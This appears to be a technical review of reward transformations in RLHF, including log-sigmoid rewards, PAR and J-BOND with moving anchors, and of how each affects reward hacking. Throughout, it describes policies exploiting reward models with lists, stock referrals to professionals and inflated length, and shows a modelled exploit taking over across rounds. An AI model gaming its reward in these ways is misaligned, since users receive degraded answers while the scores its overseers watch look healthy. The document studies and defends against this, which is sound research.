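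A larger reward model and a larger PaLM 2 model, neither of which had supplied the training reward, evaluated the results. The log-sigmoid policies had higher win rates under both evaluators at every KL level. The larger reward model was trained on the same dataset as the one that supplied the training reward, so the two may share some biases.

Wang and colleagues also counted how often policies used two known exploits. Policies trained for helpfulness tended to format answers as lists, and those trained for harmlessness often told users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional. At similar KL, both were much less common with the log-sigmoid reward. This is good evidence that changing the shape of a reward can reduce hacking even when the policy moves about as far from its starting point.

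Both parts of the transformation were necessary. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, as theory predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid alone made the results worse, because the offsets between prompts caused the reward to flatten too early for some prompts and too late for others.

The log-sigmoid also gives a way to combine rewards. Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference 90% of the time for helpfulness and 90% for harmlessness. For another response, the figures are 45% and 99%. Adding the raw scores rates the two responses as equal, because the second's harmlessness makes up for its poor helpfulness. Adding log-sigmoid rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second. With β = 1, the optimal policy favours the first by a factor of 1.8.

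This reasoning assumes that people judge the two qualities of a given response independently. In the experiments, policies trained on the combined log-sigmoid reward were more likely to beat the initial model's median on both qualities at once. The advantage appeared even at low KL, where there was little reward hacking to prevent, so it probably came from combining the scores better.

### A soft reference quantile

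Preference as Reward (PAR), which Fu and colleagues propose, is bounded on both sides. It compares a response's score r with the scores r_1, …, r_M of M responses that the SFT model wrote to the same prompt:

PAR = (1/M) · [σ(r − r_1) + … + σ(r − r_M)].

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each term is the probability that people prefer the new response to a reference response. If each term were instead 1 when the new response scores higher and 0 when it scores lower, the formula would give the share of reference responses that score lower than the new one, which is the estimated reference quantile. PAR is therefore a soft version of this quantile, in which a term is only slightly above 0.5 when the new response scores slightly higher.

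The sigmoid is the cumulative distribution function of a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of about 1.8. With many reference responses, PAR therefore equals the quantile a response would have if random noise from this distribution were added to the reference scores. When the reference scores are spread over tens of points, the noise has little effect and PAR is close to the ordinary quantile. When they lie within a point or two of one another, PAR preserves much of the spacing between scores.

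For example, suppose the reference scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A response one point above their mean has a quantile of 0.84 and a PAR reward of about 0.70. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the quantile at 0.84 but raise PAR to about 0.83. Both measures remove a prompt's arbitrary offset, but PAR still depends on the scale of the scores.

Fu and colleagues normally used ten reference responses per prompt for PAR, but one gave similar results. A quantile estimated from one stored score could only be 0, ½ or 1, while the sigmoid's value still depends on how far the new response's score exceeds the reference. Applying the sigmoid without subtracting any reference score worked much worse.

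### PAR against other rewards

Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other rewards in the PPO experiment where raw scores had led Gemma2-2B to severe reward hacking, again using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The table shows results after one pass through the data, with AlpacaEval win rates adjusted for length and MT-Bench conversations scored out of 10.

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
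|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Z-score, with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation from a running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Average of five reward models (WARM) | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
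| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Clipping failed completely here, probably because its limits moved with the running mean of the scores. As the policy's scores rose, so did the mean and the highest reward the policy could earn. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling on the raw score reduced hacking. PAR's reference scores are also fixed, so its reward always levels off at the same point.

Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum came close to PAR, although it is linear and so preserves the relative spacing of the scores. It mainly makes rewards smaller, which strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward. PAR does this too, as a side effect, because the sigmoid's slope is at most ¼. Small differences in score shrink at least fourfold, so the penalty becomes at least four times as strong relative to them. For a response that scores 4 points above the reference, it becomes about 57 times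 as strong.

Fu and colleagues used the same KL coefficient of 0.005 for every reward in the table. Wang and colleagues had to weaken the penalty for their log-sigmoid reward to reach the same KL as with raw scores. Without a comparison at equal KL, it is unclear how much of PAR's advantage comes from the shape of the reward and how much from keeping the policy closer to the SFT model.

Fu and colleagues continued the three best runs for a second pass through the data. PAR's win rate remained high, while those of WARM and the min–max reward fell. This suggests that levelling off the rewards helps in a way that merely shrinking them does not. Another measurement also supports this, because the reward model's predicted preference for the policy's responses matched the judge's win rate up to about 0.8, roughly where the sigmoid starts to flatten, but became unreliable above that.

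They also prove that under PAR the variance of the return, the total reward the critic has to predict, is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With their value of 0.999, this bound is one million, which is too loose to explain anything. A simpler argument is that PAR's reward lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed ¼ and, apart from the KL penalty, the critic always has a small range to predict.

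PAR's benefit varied between models. On a dataset of conversations about helpfulness, with OpenAI's GPT-5-nano as judge, raw rewards eventually caused reward hacking in Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero. PAR kept all three stable. Qwen3-4B showed no clear hacking with either reward, and PAR made little difference.

To check the AI judge, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of responses themselves. One preferred the PAR policy's response 70% of the time and the other 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. Both had worked on the method, so this is only a modest check.

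Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main advantage was that the win rate stayed high for longer, so it mattered less exactly when training stopped. The levelling off of the reward was also a convenient signal to stop. A developer who can evaluate checkpoints often and stop a raw-reward run at its peak may therefore gain little from PAR.

### Why PAR helped less with GRPO

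With GRPO, Gemma2-2B stayed stable under both the raw reward and PAR, while Gemma2-9B showed mild hacking late in training under both. Llama 3.1 8B showed more severe hacking with the raw reward, and its win rate fell from about 68% to 52% while the proxy reward kept rising. With PAR, its win rate also fell as the proxy reward rose, but it ended at 62%. For Qwen3-4B, the raw reward did slightly better than PAR, with a final win rate of 84% compared with 81%.

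Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to GRPO's lack of a critic, but z-scoring may be another reason. Suppose three responses score 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 points above a single reference response. PAR gives them rewards of 0.982, 0.984 and 0.985, so a higher score barely raises the reward. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of these rewards, which produces almost the same advantages as the raw scores would.

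## What happens when a rank-based reward is combined with a moving anchor?

A rank-based reward pushes the policy about equally hard on every prompt, and a moving anchor limits how fast the policy changes without tying it to a fixed reference policy. Together they should make training steady and easy to tune, but nothing in the combined objective makes the policy stop changing. The best-documented case is BOND (best-of-N distillation), which Google DeepMind has used for several of its open Gemma models. The published experiments with BOND measure proxy reward and KL but don't test for reward hacking.

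### How BOND works

Best-of-n sampling gives good responses, but each answer requires n samples. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) train a policy to produce with a single sample what best-of-n would have selected. This target depends only on the order of the scores. It is also the optimum for a reward of log q with a KL coefficient of 1/(n − 1), where q is the response's reward quantile under the reference policy.

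A large n makes the target expensive to sample, so they reach it in stages. Best-of-2 sampling from a policy that already imitates best-of-2 is the same as best-of-4 from the original policy, and each further round doubles n again. The practical version, J-BOND, always aims at the best of two responses from an anchor that follows the policy:

1. The policy writes one response to a prompt, and the anchor writes two.
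2. The reward model scores all three.
3. A supervised step makes the better of the anchor's two responses more likely.
4. A policy-gradient step gives the policy's response a reward of −log 16, about −2.77, if it scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise. From this it subtracts the log-ratio log[π(y | x)/π_anchor(y | x)] and, optionally, a baseline.
5. The two steps count equally, and an extra KL penalty towards the anchor, with strength γ, can join them.
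6. The anchor moves 2% of the way towards the new policy, which is a decay rate of 0.98.

The J in the name stands for the Jeffreys divergence, a weighted average of the KL divergences in the two directions. The supervised step reduces one and the policy-gradient step reduces the other. In a summarisation test with n = 8, weighting the two divergences equally reduced both, while using the supervised step alone raised the reward quantiles more slowly.

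The value −log 16 makes the average reward equal log q at the anchor's median. A response there scores below both anchor samples a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(log 16)/4 = log 0.5. At other quantiles the average reward is −2.77(1 − q)², which only approximates log q. With a fixed anchor and many samples, the policy-gradient step alone would still settle close to true best-of-2. Its win rate against the anchor would be 67.6% with a KL of 0.21 nats, compared with 66.7% and 0.19 nats for best-of-2.

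However, the reward for a single response is noisy. For a median response, its standard deviation is 1.2, more than twice the difference in average reward between the 50th and 75th percentiles. Sessa and colleagues accepted this noise because generating text uses more compute than any other part of training, and they averaged over batches of 128.

### What the experiments compared

The summarisation experiments compared a fixed anchor with a moving one, using the rank-based reward for both. With a fixed anchor and n = 4, 8 or 16, the reward levelled off, sooner for smaller n. When the researchers instead reset the anchor to the current policy every 1,000 steps and used n = 2 or 4, the reward kept rising. The trade-off between reward quantile and KL was essentially the same, but the moving anchor let the policy go further along that curve.

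In a test with Gemma 7B, J-BOND with an averaged anchor (decay rate 0.98) gained reward as fast as a version that copied the policy every 50 steps, and its KL from the initial model was clearly lower. Sessa and colleagues treat the two schedules as roughly equivalent, but the weights in the averaged anchor are 49 steps old on average, while the copied weights are only about 25. The averaged anchor therefore lagged further behind the policy and constrained it more. Copying every 100 steps would have been a closer match and might have reduced the difference in KL.

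On Gemma 2B, reward rose faster when the anchor moved 5% or 10% of the way to the policy at each step than when it moved 1%. Raising γ from 0 to 2 slowed the policy's movement and improved the trade-off between reward and drift.

The comparison with ordinary RLHF used REINFORCE with raw scores, a fixed anchor and four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 1. REINFORCE's results depended heavily on the penalty strength, with higher values leading to less reward. J-BOND's reward kept improving while its KL rose linearly, and it had more reward at a given KL than any of the four REINFORCE runs.

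This result can't be credited to the combination of ranks and averaging, because J-BOND also had a supervised step and scored three responses per prompt, while REINFORCE scored two. No run used J-BOND with raw scores and the same averaged anchor, which would show what the ranks add. All the curves use the reward model that was used to train the policies. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that their reward is more resistant to hacking because it ignores the scale of the scores and penalises bad responses more than it favours excellent ones, but they did not test this.

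No later experiment seems to isolate the joint effect either. Zhang and Ba paired an averaged anchor with GRPO's z-scores, and Choi and colleagues studied group ranks without testing what an averaged anchor adds. Tasks with right-or-wrong answers would be poorly suited to measuring the effect. If tied responses share their average rank, the gap between a correct and a wrong answer is always 2G/(G − 1) on the scale from −2 to 2, however many answers are correct, so ranking only removes GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

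### What the Gemma reports reveal

Sessa and colleagues state that J-BOND was used to train Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1. As evidence of its success, they cite the first Gemma report, *Gemma* (2024), which calls the method "a novel reinforcement learning algorithm". In that report, people preferred the 7-billion-parameter model to Mistral 7B in 61.2% of comparisons on about 1,000 instruction-following prompts, and in 63.5% on about 400 safety prompts. These human judgements are independent of the reward model, but they are weak evidence about the training algorithm because the two companies' models differ in nearly everything.

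Later Google DeepMind reports differ in how much detail they give about reinforcement learning. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes an algorithm similar to Gemma 1.1's, with a reward model about ten times the size of the policy, and cites WARP for averaging models from runs with different settings. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) is the most explicit, naming "improved versions" of BOND, WARP and WARM (which averages reward models), but it does not describe the improvements. Gemma 3's rewards also included the results of running code and checking answers to mathematics problems, which are harder to exploit than a learned reward. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) mentions a post-training approach similar to Gemma 3's but names none of the three methods.

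The reports on Gemma 2 and 3 include experiments that remove or change one component at a time, but these test choices such as distillation, attention and image resolution. None of the three later reports isolates the effect of BOND or WARP. The use of BOND and WARP in released models shows that a large developer found them practical, but not how much either contributed or whether they reduced reward hacking.

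### Why the policy keeps moving

With a rank-based reward, the same KL coefficient works with different reward models because ranks don't depend on the scale of the scores. In J-BOND, the coefficient on the log-ratio is 1, and each completed round of best-of-2 moves the policy 0.19 nats from its anchor on every prompt. However, the policy moves just as far on prompts where the scores barely differ. If small errors in the reward model determine the ranking on those prompts, they push the policy in the same direction every round.

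With a moving anchor, the coefficient no longer determines where training ends. After k rounds, the policy matches best-of-2ᵏ from the initial model, and its KL from that model approaches k log 2 − 1. The KL keeps growing by about 0.69 nats per round, which fits the straight line in the J-BOND experiments. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an n eventually causes over-optimisation, but their iterative method doubles n every round.

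The flat top of J-BOND's reward protects against exploits only briefly. Within one round, best-of-2 can make an exploit at most twice as likely. But the anchor then learns the exploit too, and the next round can double its probability again. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which 1% of the initial model's responses contain a worthless exploit that the reward model scores above everything else. It assumes each round reaches its target exactly.

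| Completed rounds | Equivalent n | KL from anchor (nats) | KL from initial model (nats) | Share of exploits | True win rate against initial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 4% | 77% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.19 | 1.20 | 8% | 82% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.19 | 1.84 | 15% | 80% |
| 6 | 64 | 0.19 | 3.17 | 47% | 52% |
| 8 | 256 | 0.19 | 4.55 | 92% | 8% |

Quality peaks after three rounds and has collapsed by the eighth. In every round, the KL from the anchor is the same, and the reward model scores the policy's response above the anchor's in 67% of comparisons. A developer who tracked only those two numbers would see no sign of the collapse. Rarer exploits take longer to appear and then spread just as fast. One that starts in a millionth of responses reaches 0.1% after ten rounds and 65% after twenty, if training samples it at all.

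Group ranks with an averaged anchor should behave similarly. They compare a response with others from the current policy rather than from the anchor, but the two comparisons are nearly identical when the anchor follows the policy closely. The ranks stop pushing the policy to change only when the responses in a group tie. If answers are simply right or wrong, this happens once the policy solves every problem, which is a sensible place to stop. But a reward model almost always gives different texts slightly different scores, so ties become common only if the policy has collapsed into repeating itself, a weakness that z-scores share.

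### Restoring a stopping point

One remedy is to keep the reference for the quantile fixed and let only the KL anchor move. With a reward of log q and a coefficient of 1, k rounds then lead to best-of-(k + 1) instead of best-of-2ᵏ. After eight rounds, the policy in the example would produce exploits 9% of the time and have a true win rate of 82%. It would take 255 rounds to reach the same policy that the moving reference reaches in eight.

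Strictly, this slows the policy without stopping it. The policy stops completely if the quantile is estimated from a limited number of stored scores, because once every response scores higher than all of them, the rewards are equal and no longer push the policy. Until then, dividing by the group's standard deviation would keep the push at full strength. If storing scores for each prompt is impractical, a model can learn to predict the quantile. Sessa and colleagues trained one with a single reference response per prompt at each step, and it worked about as well as estimates from 16 samples.

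A second KL penalty towards the initial model also gives the policy a point at which it can settle, but this penalty has to be a substantial share of the total to keep that point close to the initial model. Suppose J-BOND's policy-gradient step split its log-ratio penalty between the initial model and the moving anchor. In the idealised case, the policy could settle about 1.4 nats from the initial model with an equal split, but about 14 nats away if the initial model had only a tenth of the penalty. The exploit in the example would have taken over long before the policy moved that far.

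The remaining option is to stop the run when an independent measure stops improving. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a Qwen3-4B model trained with GRPO on school mathematics. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 81.7% to 94.62% in 100 steps. Another 150 steps raised it to 94.85%, a gain of three problems out of 1,319, and the guide concludes that the run should have stopped earlier. The extra steps only wasted computation, because the reward and the test both measured correct answers. With a learned reward model, they could have made the policy worse, so the stopping measure has to be a gold reward.

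Early stopping is the most general of these remedies because it doesn't depend on where the reward model starts to fail. It does require evaluating often enough to catch the decline, since the true win rate in the table falls from 80% to 52% in two rounds.

### Choosing the settings

The studies used quite different values, and no experiment has tuned them together.

| Setting | Values used |
|---|---|
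| Decay rate and update interval | 0.98 every step (J-BOND); 0.99 every step (WARP); 0.99 every ten steps (Zhang and Ba) |
| KL coefficient | 1, plus an extra 0 to 2 (J-BOND); 0.1 (WARP) |
| Responses per prompt | One from the policy and two from the anchor (J-BOND); eight from the policy (Choi and colleagues); 100 stored reference responses (InfAlign) |
| Scale of the rank-based reward | −2.77 or 0 (J-BOND); −2 to 2 (Choi and colleagues) |
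| Ties | No penalty for matching the worse anchor response (J-BOND); half a win (InfAlign); a full win (QRPO) |

The three combinations of decay rate and update interval in the table give average ages of 49, 99 and about 1,000 steps. A developer who changes the interval should adjust the decay rate to keep the average age the same.

The scale of the ranks and the KL coefficient are also best set together, since only their ratio affects the balance between reward and penalty. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) maps ranks to a range from 0 to 1. Replacing a range of −2 to 2 with this one makes the same KL coefficient four times as strong relative to the reward, unless a later step normalises the advantages.

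Larger groups make ranks less noisy but require generating more text, and one answer still always ranks last. If seven of eight answers are correct and the developer ranks all eight by quality, three of the correct ones get negative advantages on the scale from −2 to 2. *From Absolute to Relative* clips the advantages to avoid penalising correct answers in strong groups.

How ties are handled can change what the policy learns, even in J-BOND. The rule in the paper's main text penalises a response only if it scores strictly below both anchor responses, while a formula in the appendix also penalises a tie with the lower one. The two rules are equivalent for continuous scores, but not when answers are simply right or wrong. If the anchor solves a problem with probability p, the main-text rule gives a correct answer an average reward 2.77p² higher than a wrong one. That difference is 0.03 for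 a problem the anchor solves 10% of the time and 2.25 for one it solves 90% of the time. Under the appendix's rule the difference is 2.77(1 − p²), which is 2.74 and 0.53 for the same two problems. The policy-gradient step therefore concentrates on easy problems under the main-text rule and on hard ones under the appendix's.

### Measurements that reveal failure

The training reward is almost useless for measuring how good the policy is. Group ranks have the same average in every group. Whether the policy and anchor are both excellent or both terrible, J-BOND's reward averages −0.92 when they are equally good and −0.46 when the policy is a full round ahead. Training logs should therefore include the raw reward-model score and the KL from both the initial model and the anchor.

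Detecting reward hacking requires regularly comparing the policy with the initial model on held-out prompts, scored by an independent judge. Comparing it only with the previous checkpoint is not enough, because a biased judge can slightly prefer each new checkpoint while quality declines over many checkpoints. Response length, the share of answers formatted as lists and the frequency of stock phrases are easy to track and can give an earlier warning. The spread of raw scores within each group can too. When it shrinks towards the reward model's error, the ranks mostly reflect noise but still produce full-sized updates.

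In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small Gemma 4 model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, collapsed within 60 steps, losing all its accuracy and its reward for correct formatting. The loss and the size of the gradient before clipping both spiked. When the researchers reran the same configuration with the same seeds, it did not collapse. One stable run is therefore weak evidence that a combination of settings is safe, so a developer comparing anchors or reward transformations needs several runs of each.
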